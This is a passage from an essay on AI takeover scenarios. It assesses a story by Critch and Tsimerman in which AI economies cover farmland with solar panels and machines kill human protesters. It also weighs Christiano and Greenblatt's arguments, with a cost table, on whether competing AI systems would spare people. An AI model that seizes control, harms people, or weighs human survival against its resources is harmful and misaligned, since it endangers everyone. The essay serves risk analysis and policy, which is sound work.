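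In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is harmless to machines gets worse. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the rest starve within a few years after farming ends.

Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility, without odds. Its dates look too early for the part about land. To cover an area equal to all cropland by 2035, data centres and robot industries would have to double their power use about every nine months from now, and there would be little reason to build on wheat fields while deserts were still empty. But the food supply could fail long before solar panels covered every farm. If AI built on cropland, it would need only seven doublings to take as large a share of the world's crops as American biofuel does,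 and to raise food prices just as sharply. People with no income would then go hungry while most fields were still growing food.

The story also depends on two changes in law that let robots keep their earnings and vote. Under present law, the same machines would enrich their owners, and human voters could forbid panels on farmland. The story is therefore a warning about giving up those powers before people have secured their food supply.

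### While the Earth is most of what AI can reach

A superintelligence that could use all of the Sun's energy would give up less than a billionth of it by leaving the Earth alone. An AI economy that couldn't yet build much in space might have to give up far more to spare the land people use. Farms and pastures cover about a third of the world's land, so if AI had filled the deserts and still depended on solar power from the ground, leaving farms and pastures alone would mean giving up as much as a third of the energy it could otherwise have. An AI willing to give up a thousandth of its resources for people would easily protect them once it could use the whole Sun, but not while it still depended on land.

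Christiano and Greenblatt respond that an AI that thinks far ahead would count the early sacrifice as a delay, and that a month's delay matters very little over billions of years. This is a sound answer for a patient AI without rivals, but an AI that is impatient or has rivals could lose far more by waiting a month.

| Who waits a month | What the month costs |
|---|---|
| A patient AI with no rivals, planning to settle other galaxies | About two parts in a hundred billion of what it could reach |
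| A company that values next year's income 10 percent less than this year's | 0.8 percent of the value of its plans |
| An AI whose rivals double in size every year | It ends up 6 percent smaller than they are |
| An AI whose rivals double in size every three months | It ends up 21 percent smaller than they are |

Christiano thought conflict between AI systems was the most likely reason people would die after a takeover, and the last two rows show why. Moving a few days faster gains nothing for AI systems as a whole, but it can let one of them take a larger share from the others. Greenblatt also lists impatience and an uncoordinated industrial race among the cases where a small motive to spare people would fail.

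Companies and governments are already building AI in competition with one another, and investors expect a return within years. Their successors may one day have all the Sun's energy and no reason to compete with people for the Earth's resources, but decisions about farmland, rivers and power grids will come earlier, when these pressures still make it hard to wait.

Most of that loss comes from waiting while competitors don't. If every company had to keep its panels off farmland, none would fall behind the others, and each would lose only a little time. The rule would have to cover all the serious competitors, and people would have to adopt it while they could still enforce it.
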